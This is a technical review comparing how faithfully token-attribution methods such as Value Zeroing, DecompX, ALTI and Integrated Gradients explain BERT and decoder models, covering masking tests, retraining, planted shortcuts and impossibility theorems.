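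Even the best correlations look low, partly because of short sentences with a single decisive word. If "pictures" is the only word that matters, the blank-out scores of the other words are close to zero and their order is mostly noise. A score that always ranked "pictures" first and the others at random would have an average correlation of $3/(n+1)$ for $n$ tokens, which is 0.27 for ten. Value Zeroing's 0.26 and 0.31 could therefore mean that it finds the decisive word nearly every time, or that it finds it less often but orders the rest somewhat better than chance. A correlation over all tokens doesn't distinguish these cases, but the share of sentences in which the two rankings have the same top token would.

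In an example of the more favourable case, fine-tuned BERT had to choose between "were" and "is" in a sentence with the plural subject "pictures" and the distracting singular noun "hat". Blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of "were" by 0.99. Value Zeroing gave "pictures" a high score. Gradient-based methods tended to highlight "hat", and attention-based scores favoured the classification token, which plays no part in this task.

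### DecompX and its objections to the Value Zeroing test

DecompX's main test is close to comprehensiveness. Modarressi and colleagues replaced the top-scored tokens with [MASK], a token used in BERT's training, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability across removal sizes. They used four datasets: SST-2, MNLI, HateXplain and QNLI, where the task is to classify whether a sentence answers a question. The table shows the main BERT results alongside those for DecompX with one part removed. Higher values are better.

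| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
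| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |

DecompX also did best when the test kept only the top-scored tokens. With 10 percent of the tokens kept, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.9 percent by 2.6 points with DecompX, 7.3 points with the next best vector-based method, and 15.6 points with the best gradient-based one. A third test trained a new BERT on only the top-scored tokens. The model's accuracy on SST-2 was 92.2 percent with tokens chosen by DecompX and 88.3 percent with those chosen by ALTI.

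DecompX's lead depends heavily on including the classifier. Without it, DecompX falls behind ALTI on SST-2 and HateXplain, and beats Integrated Gradients only on MNLI. The scores also lose their sign, because Modarressi and colleagues then use the length of each token's vector. Signs should help a great deal in this test. In a positive review that calls a film slow but brilliant, "slow" may have a large effect on the output, but masking it would make the model more confident. An unsigned score may therefore rank "slow" near the top, when a signed score puts it at the bottom.

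The gradient-based methods in this comparison also gave unsigned scores, because Modarressi and colleagues reduced each token's gradient vector to its length. They computed Integrated Gradients with a step size of 0.1, or only about ten points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that DecompX is better than signed Integrated Gradients with more points, though it may well be.

Comparing DecompX without the classifier to GlobEnc with feed-forward networks in the table gives a fairly direct test of rollout. The two cover almost the same parts of the model, but DecompX carries vectors through the layers while GlobEnc multiplies their lengths. DecompX did better on MNLI, QNLI and HateXplain, by 0.026 to 0.058, and worse on SST-2, by 0.038. Keeping the direction of the vectors therefore seems to help, but far less than including the classifier does on SST-2 and HateXplain.

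In an appendix, Modarressi and colleagues report that Value Zeroing combined by rollout did poorly on RoBERTa with SST-2 and MNLI. They acknowledge that a difference in set-up may have contributed, since Mohebbi and colleagues had the model fill a gap instead of classifying a text. But they see two larger problems with the original test of Value Zeroing as a whole-model score.

Their first objection is that rollout loses information by reducing each layer to single numbers. This applies equally to GlobEnc and ALTI. It also means that a poor whole-model result isn't evidence against Value Zeroing's layer scores, which the method was mainly designed to provide. Rollout may even suit Value Zeroing less than the others, because its scores deliberately exclude what a token's residual connection preserves. A plain product of Value Zeroing's matrices would therefore omit the most direct route from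 a token's input vector to its final representation.

The second objection is that blank-out scores are computed by removing one token at a time, so they understate the importance of redundant words, such as the two adjectives in "The movie was great and amusing". This is a good reason not to use blank-out correlation for reviews. It matters less for sentences in which only one noun determines the verb's form, though some BLiMP sentences also contain a second clue such as "many". The objection makes Value Zeroing's lead less informative, but it gives no reason to think another method would have come first in a better test on the same sentences.

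### What the papers agree on

In each of these papers, the new method outperforms the older ones. As with the methods for generated text, a paper's ranking of the methods it did not introduce is more reliable evidence than its result for the new method.

By that standard, GlobEnc is less faithful than both ALTI and Integrated Gradients on BERT. The DecompX paper ranks it below both on all four datasets, and Mohebbi and colleagues do so before and after fine-tuning. The ALTI paper's comprehensiveness results for BERT show the same order on three of four datasets. On the fourth, Yelp, GlobEnc scored slightly better than Integrated Gradients (0.118 versus 0.111).

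ALTI's lead over Integrated Gradients is less certain. In tests outside the ALTI paper, ALTI did better on SST-2, HateXplain and pre-trained BERT, while Integrated Gradients did better on MNLI, QNLI and fine-tuned BERT. The comparison with plain norms is also uncertain. Ferrando and colleagues found that norms were much worse than ALTI when they included the residual and first normalization, but norms that included neither were about as good as ALTI in the blank-out test on pre-trained BERT (0.19 and 0.17).

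The choice of test can also reverse a ranking, as it did for the two versions of relevance propagation that You and colleagues compared.

Studies that don't introduce an attribution method should be less prone to bias, but the early ones also conflict. Ferrando and colleagues report that *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) found gradient-based methods more faithful than the alternatives. In the ERASER results above, however, LIME had higher comprehensiveness than gradients. Neither study tested GlobEnc, ALTI, Value Zeroing or DecompX, which came later.

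### Results on current decoders

Nearly all of these results come from encoders with at most a few hundred million parameters. Jantsch and colleagues compare methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a decoder with 8 billion parameters. Their own method, LTP, comes first again, so the rest of the table is more informative. Each score in the table combines the two parts of their test, one keeping the top-scored tokens and the other removing them, and higher is better.

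| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, average | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
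| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Simple attention scores do surprisingly well, while rollout does worse than random scores on factual statements. Both start from the same attention weights, so the difference comes from how they combine them. Averaging the weights works better than multiplying them, as rollout does, on all three datasets. In encoders, rollout had usually done better than attention from the last layer alone, but in a decoder it gives the earliest tokens higher scores regardless of their content.

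Jantsch and colleagues also left special tokens out of the ranking for factual statements, and in the other two tasks they tested only words from the paragraph or review. This helps attention weights, since much of the weight given to unimportant tokens falls on tokens excluded from the test. In the test on BERT, by contrast, attention-based scores tended to favour the classification token. Attention weights may therefore be a fairly good guide to which words in a passage matter, at least when the answer is a short phrase that the model can copy, but a poor guide when all tokens are ranked.

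Huang and Chan's comparison supports the same conclusion, since attention weights and Value Zeroing both beat Grad-ELLM on one of the two decoders when BoolQ is excluded. This is also the only result on a current decoder that supports Value Zeroing as a whole-model score. Jantsch and colleagues did not test Value Zeroing. The only context-mixing method they included, Information Flow Routes, did worse than random scores on two of the three datasets.

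When the test removes the top-scored words from film reviews, only LTP does much better than random scores. The area under the probability curve, where lower is better, is 69.3 for LTP, 84.4 for random scores, and between 79.7 and 91.6 for the other methods. A long review usually repeats its verdict, so the model can recover it from the remaining words.

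## Why faithfulness tests disagree, and proposed repairs

### Redundant words

Masking tests can make a correct attribution look wrong when several words carry the same information. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a test masks "great", a classifier can still tell from "liked" that the review is positive. Its output barely changes, so a method that ranked "great" first looks wrong, even if the classifier relied on "great" in the full review. The function min(1, a+b) showed the same problem.

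Removing several words together, as comprehensiveness does, helps only if the method ranks both clues highly, which a faithful method might not do. If "liked" had no effect on the classifier while "great" was present, "liked" should get a low score, so the test would leave it in the text and remove other words.

Madsen and colleagues solve this by computing the scores again after each removal. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should put "liked" first, and the test removes it next. But the test now evaluates a new explanation for each altered text, while someone who reads a heat map sees only the first explanation. Removing words in large batches can also leave some redundancy in place. When Madsen and colleagues removed exactly one token at a time, the results changed somewhat but their conclusions did not.

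Part of the model's recovery may come from attention, which can shift towards "liked" when "great" is removed. Huang and Chan propose a version of their test that keeps the attention weights from the original text, so that a change in output comes mainly from the content of the removed words. This prevents compensation through attention, but the output will still barely change if "liked" was already contributing enough on its own. This version also misses words that matter because they direct attention to other words.

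### Texts with holes and retrained models

A text with half its words masked is unlike anything most models normally process, so a drop in the model's confidence may reflect the loss of important information or just the unfamiliar input. BERT's training masked about 15 percent of tokens, but a faithfulness test may mask any share up to 100 percent. Fine-tuning on complete texts can also make a model less able to handle the mask token. Comparing the result with random masking helps only partly, because masking some words disrupts a sentence more than masking others. An attribution method could score well just by selecting the words whose masking makes the sentence incoherent.

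ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", came from computer vision. It makes the altered inputs familiar by training new models on them:

1. Score the words of every text in the dataset.
2. Mask the top 10 percent of words in each text.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Repeat this for 20 percent, 30 percent and so on, and compare the results with those of models trained on randomly masked texts.

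If the attribution method found the important words, models retrained with those words masked should do worse than models trained on randomly masked texts. Madsen and colleagues propose Recursive ROAR, which also recomputes the scores at each step. They tested it on an artificial problem with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the answer, all of it redundant. Unlike ordinary ROAR, Recursive ROAR matched the results of the ideal removal order.

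They then tested four methods on eight datasets, with both a BiLSTM and RoBERTa. The table gives some of the scores. A score of 100 would mean the first removal destroyed everything useful in the text, and 0 means the method did no better than random masking.

| Dataset | Attention, BiLSTM | Gradient norm, BiLSTM | Integrated Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradient norm, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
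|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Relations between sentences (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes notes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| Synthetic questions (bAbI-3) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best in every test. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients did best on RoBERTa but worse than random masking on the BiLSTM. It also took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient and often scored lower. Attention did well on the BiLSTM for nearly every dataset, including the diabetes notes, where Jain and Wallace had also found that changing the attention weights could change predictions. Some of these figures are very uncertain. For example, the 95 percent interval for the −27.9 runs from about −77 to −10.

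The largest drops in performance usually came after masking the first 10 or 20 percent of tokens. Madsen and colleagues take this to mean that the methods rank the most important tokens fairly well and the rest poorly.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. With steps of 10 percent and five random seeds, testing one method on one dataset requires training about 45 new models. More fundamentally, none of them is the model that someone wanted to explain. A model trained without "great" may learn to rely on "liked", whether or not the original model did. The result therefore describes a type of model on a dataset, not any particular trained model.

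*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit on applying one model's explanation to another. If two features contain nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. A ranking that stays the same across these models must then misdescribe one of them or leave the two features unranked. This strengthens the objection to the ALTI paper's stability test.

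Retraining can also leak the answer. If a method correctly scores "bad" as evidence for a negative review, the test masks "bad" in negative reviews but often leaves it in positive ones, so the retrained model can learn that "bad" means "positive". RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly at 60 percent masking, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to this kind of leak. They argue that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

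### Training on masked texts from the start

A faithfulness test needs no retraining if the model has already learned to handle missing words. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) teach RoBERTa to do this during fine-tuning. They leave half of the texts in each training batch complete to preserve normal performance. In each of the remaining texts, they mask a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all. Because they choose the tokens at random, the positions of the masks don't reveal the answer.

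They also check whether the test inputs are familiar to the model. They record the model's internal values on randomly masked validation texts, then calculate how unusual the values are for texts masked according to an explanation. A very low p-value indicates that the inputs are unfamiliar, but a high one doesn't prove that they are familiar, only that the test found no difference.

Across 16 datasets, methods that mask words were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones. Masking scores should be more accurate when the inputs are familiar to the model, but the comparison also favours masking methods because the test masks words too. This bias is clearest for a method that searches for the masking order that most reduces the model's performance. It optimises the test result directly, so a good result isn't independent evidence that its scores are faithful.

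However, the test works only on a model trained with masked texts. An auditor would have to fine-tune a model already in use before testing it, which changes the model. A method that succeeds on a model trained this way also might not do equally well on an ordinary one.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) moves masking into pretraining. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct texts in which a random share of the tokens is masked. The share varies between blocks of the same text, so the model sees many combinations of present and missing words. It learns that [MASK] means there is no information at a position. Ordinary decoders train on complete text, so they have no token with this learned meaning.

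The Steerling paper sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of a specified change within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires that the model's training included changes of that kind. An ordinary decoder isn't trained on text with words blanked out, so blanking them out violates the validity condition, however well the scores predict the result.

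Steerling-8B computes its input scores with Integrated Gradients, using [MASK] as the baseline. Only the endpoints of the path from the baseline are states the model was trained on, although the paper describes the whole path that way. Points in between blend the vector for [MASK] with the vector for a word, which never happens in training. Even with a baseline seen in training, the scores can disagree with masking tests, because Integrated Gradients may divide credit between redundant words when masking either one alone has no effect. The paper's four interpretability metrics don't test for this disagreement, because they concern the human-readable concepts built into the model, not its input scores.

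On average, Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the benchmark results of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That comparison doesn't isolate how much masking lowers performance, because Steerling-8B, unlike those models, also generates text by diffusion and has a module for concepts.

### How much text the test keeps

Zhao and Shan tried to avoid badly damaged inputs by keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, instead of keeping all the top-scored words and removing the rest. A second version of their test removes each word with that probability. Both versions compare the model's output distribution before and after the change.

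Huang and Chan point out that the size of the scores then determines how much text the test keeps. Suppose one method scores four words 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and another squares those scores to get 0.64, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. Both rank the words identically, but the test keeps an average of 1.4 words for the first method and 0.76 for the second. The first will usually get a better result simply because the model receives more words. In the version that removes words, larger scores improve the result by deleting more of the text.

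This happened on a large scale when Huang and Chan applied the original test to film reviews with Llama:

| Method | Average number of words kept | Result of the keeping test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLift | 20 | 0.087 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

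Random scores came second and Value Zeroing last. To correct for the amount of text, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each text and method so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a set target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ is the score of word $i$. The power changes the size of the scores but not their order. In the four-word example, a power of ½ turns the second method's scores into the first's, so both methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

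With this control, random scores ranked last on the same film-review dataset for both Llama and Mistral, and Value Zeroing ranked first on one model and second on the other. Much of the original ranking therefore reflected the number of words kept.

Even with this control, random scores beat every method on one of the two models when the test removed words from the short reviews in SST-2, and they came second on the other. Huang and Chan also found that the methods generally beat random scores only for targets above about 0.5, but they can't tell whether this is because the models need most of the text for context or because the methods rank the top words badly. The test also still replaces word vectors with zeros, so the inputs remain unnatural.

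### Planted shortcuts

In all these tests, researchers remove words and infer what the model used from how its behavior changes. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* instead creates cases in which the decisive word is known. For example, researchers could add an invented word to some training reviews and label all of those reviews positive. If the trained model classifies even scathing reviews as positive whenever they contain that word, a faithful method should rank the word first.

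This is useful in practice because real datasets contain accidental shortcuts of this kind, and developers want to find them. The paper tested many configurations of four popular methods and found that some configurations earlier researchers had dismissed as inferior could outperform the supposedly superior ones. As with Recursive ROAR, the results depended on both the model and the task.

When a test uses a planted shortcut, a failure is more informative than a success. A method that misses a word known to decide the answer can't be trusted to find similar shortcuts. But a single invented word that decides the answer on its own is easy to find, so a success doesn't show how the method handles two redundant words of praise, or words that matter only in combination. Madsen and colleagues (2021) considered planted shortcuts the most valid of the existing approaches they reviewed, but warned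 that a model may behave very differently on texts without a shortcut. With entirely artificial tasks, the whole correct explanation is known in advance, but this approach can't be used on real data and assumes that the model solves the task in the intended way.

### When two valid tests prefer opposite explanations

Better experiments can't remove every disagreement. Suppose a text has three words, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a model gives these scores to the class it predicts:

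| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 1.0 |
| $a$ | 1.0 |
| $b$, $c$ | 0.9 |
| $b$ | 0.4 |
| $a$, $c$ | 0.3 |

One explanation selects the word $a$ and another selects the word $b$. Keeping only $a$ leaves the score at 1.0, while keeping only $b$ lowers it by 0.6, so $a$ does better on sufficiency. Removing $a$ lowers the score by 0.1, while removing $b$ lowers it by 0.7, so $b$ does better on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because $a$ is enough for the prediction, but the prediction in the full text depends more on $b$.

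Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they consider infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict changes in the output:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

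Here $\phi$ is the list of attribution scores, $s$ is the model's output and $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input $x$. Lower values are better. In the proof, an input has four features, the model's output is 20, and each change removes one feature, which lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 depending on the feature. The table compares three explanations. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are based on each explanation's top two features.

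| Attribution scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features on their own produce an output of only 1. The proof's example shows that this reversal can occur even when adding a feature never lowers the output. The drop in score from adding $c$ to $a$ in the three-word example therefore doesn't account for such reversals in general.

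### Choosing a test for its use

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful", meaning that it describes the model accurately, is incomplete because highlighting a word doesn't specify the claim being made about it. The highlight could mean that the prediction depends on the word or that the word is enough to produce the prediction. To test either claim, researchers must choose which altered inputs to compare, which responses count as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues express eight existing tests in terms of these three choices and argue that researchers must justify the choices by the intended use.

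Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose these reasons. The values divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the model's inputs. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short. The bank's method allows this, but the researchers illustrate it with a much stronger applicant.

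It is harder to decide how to treat interactions between factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points evenly between credit history and credit use, so a notice that gives the top two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place and both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule that handles both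 cases.

The same reasoning applies to text. Someone who wants to shorten a document without changing a classifier's decision needs words that are sufficient. Comprehensiveness is the relevant measure for checking whether the decision would change if a phrase were removed, although it is also enough to remove that phrase and see the result.

Madsen and colleagues (2021) hoped Recursive ROAR would become a standardised benchmark, which would make results comparable between papers. They also concluded that researchers have to measure faithfulness separately for each model and task, so they did not expect the benchmark to identify a single best method. A shared benchmark would still help with those separate measurements, but the reversals mean that its ranking would answer only one question. If the use determines the test, researchers could choose whichever use favours their method. Stating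 the use before running the comparison would reduce that risk.

Attribution methods disagree for similar reasons. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to choices that papers often leave unstated, such as the baseline or what it means for a feature to be missing. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, though reporting a choice doesn't show that it suits the purpose.

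### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some scores can't reliably serve certain uses. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows this for someone who has only one feature's attribution score and wants to know how the model's output would change if that feature changed somewhat. The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change from the baseline output, as those of Integrated Gradients do. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if it scores each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of the features.

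For example, two models with a single input feature could both output 0 at the baseline value of 0 and 1 at the actual value of 1. The first model's output rises steadily in between. The second's rises to 2 at the halfway point, then falls, and is still falling at the actual value. Every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, because that is the difference between the two outputs. We therefore can't tell from the score whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. The score does correctly give the effect of setting the feature back to its baseline.

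The general result needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary over a range around its current value, and part of the baseline lies within that range but outside the smaller neighbourhood that the question concerns.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.

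Bilodeau and colleagues then prove that, for any behaviour in the neighbourhood and any score, some model has both. It follows that a score can't distinguish between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, across all the models in the class. If $p$ is the lowest probability of a correct answer for any rising model, and $q$ the lowest for any falling model, then

$$p + q \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives $p = q = 0.5$ and does equally well in the worst case. The scores may still be informative for the models that training usually produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several tabular and image datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, came close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly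 beat guessing on images. The experiments did not include text.

The theorems cover Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, but not plain gradients, which correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change. They also don't cover attention weights, norms, ALTI or Value Zeroing, because those scores don't add up to a difference in the model's output. They don't apply as stated to DecompX, because its scores add up to the logit itself and depend on how the network is built. This doesn't show that the excluded scores are reliable. The theorems limit what anyone can infer from scores that are complete and linear. They don't compare methods, although Sarpong and Commey describe the result as proof that disagreement among methods is unavoidable.

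Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the question precisely and running the model on the relevant inputs. To find out whether the plural "pictures" made a model choose "do", a researcher can replace it with "picture" and see whether the model switches to "does". This takes one extra run and no attribution score. Questions about combinations of words need many more runs, and the answers cover only the changes the researcher tried.
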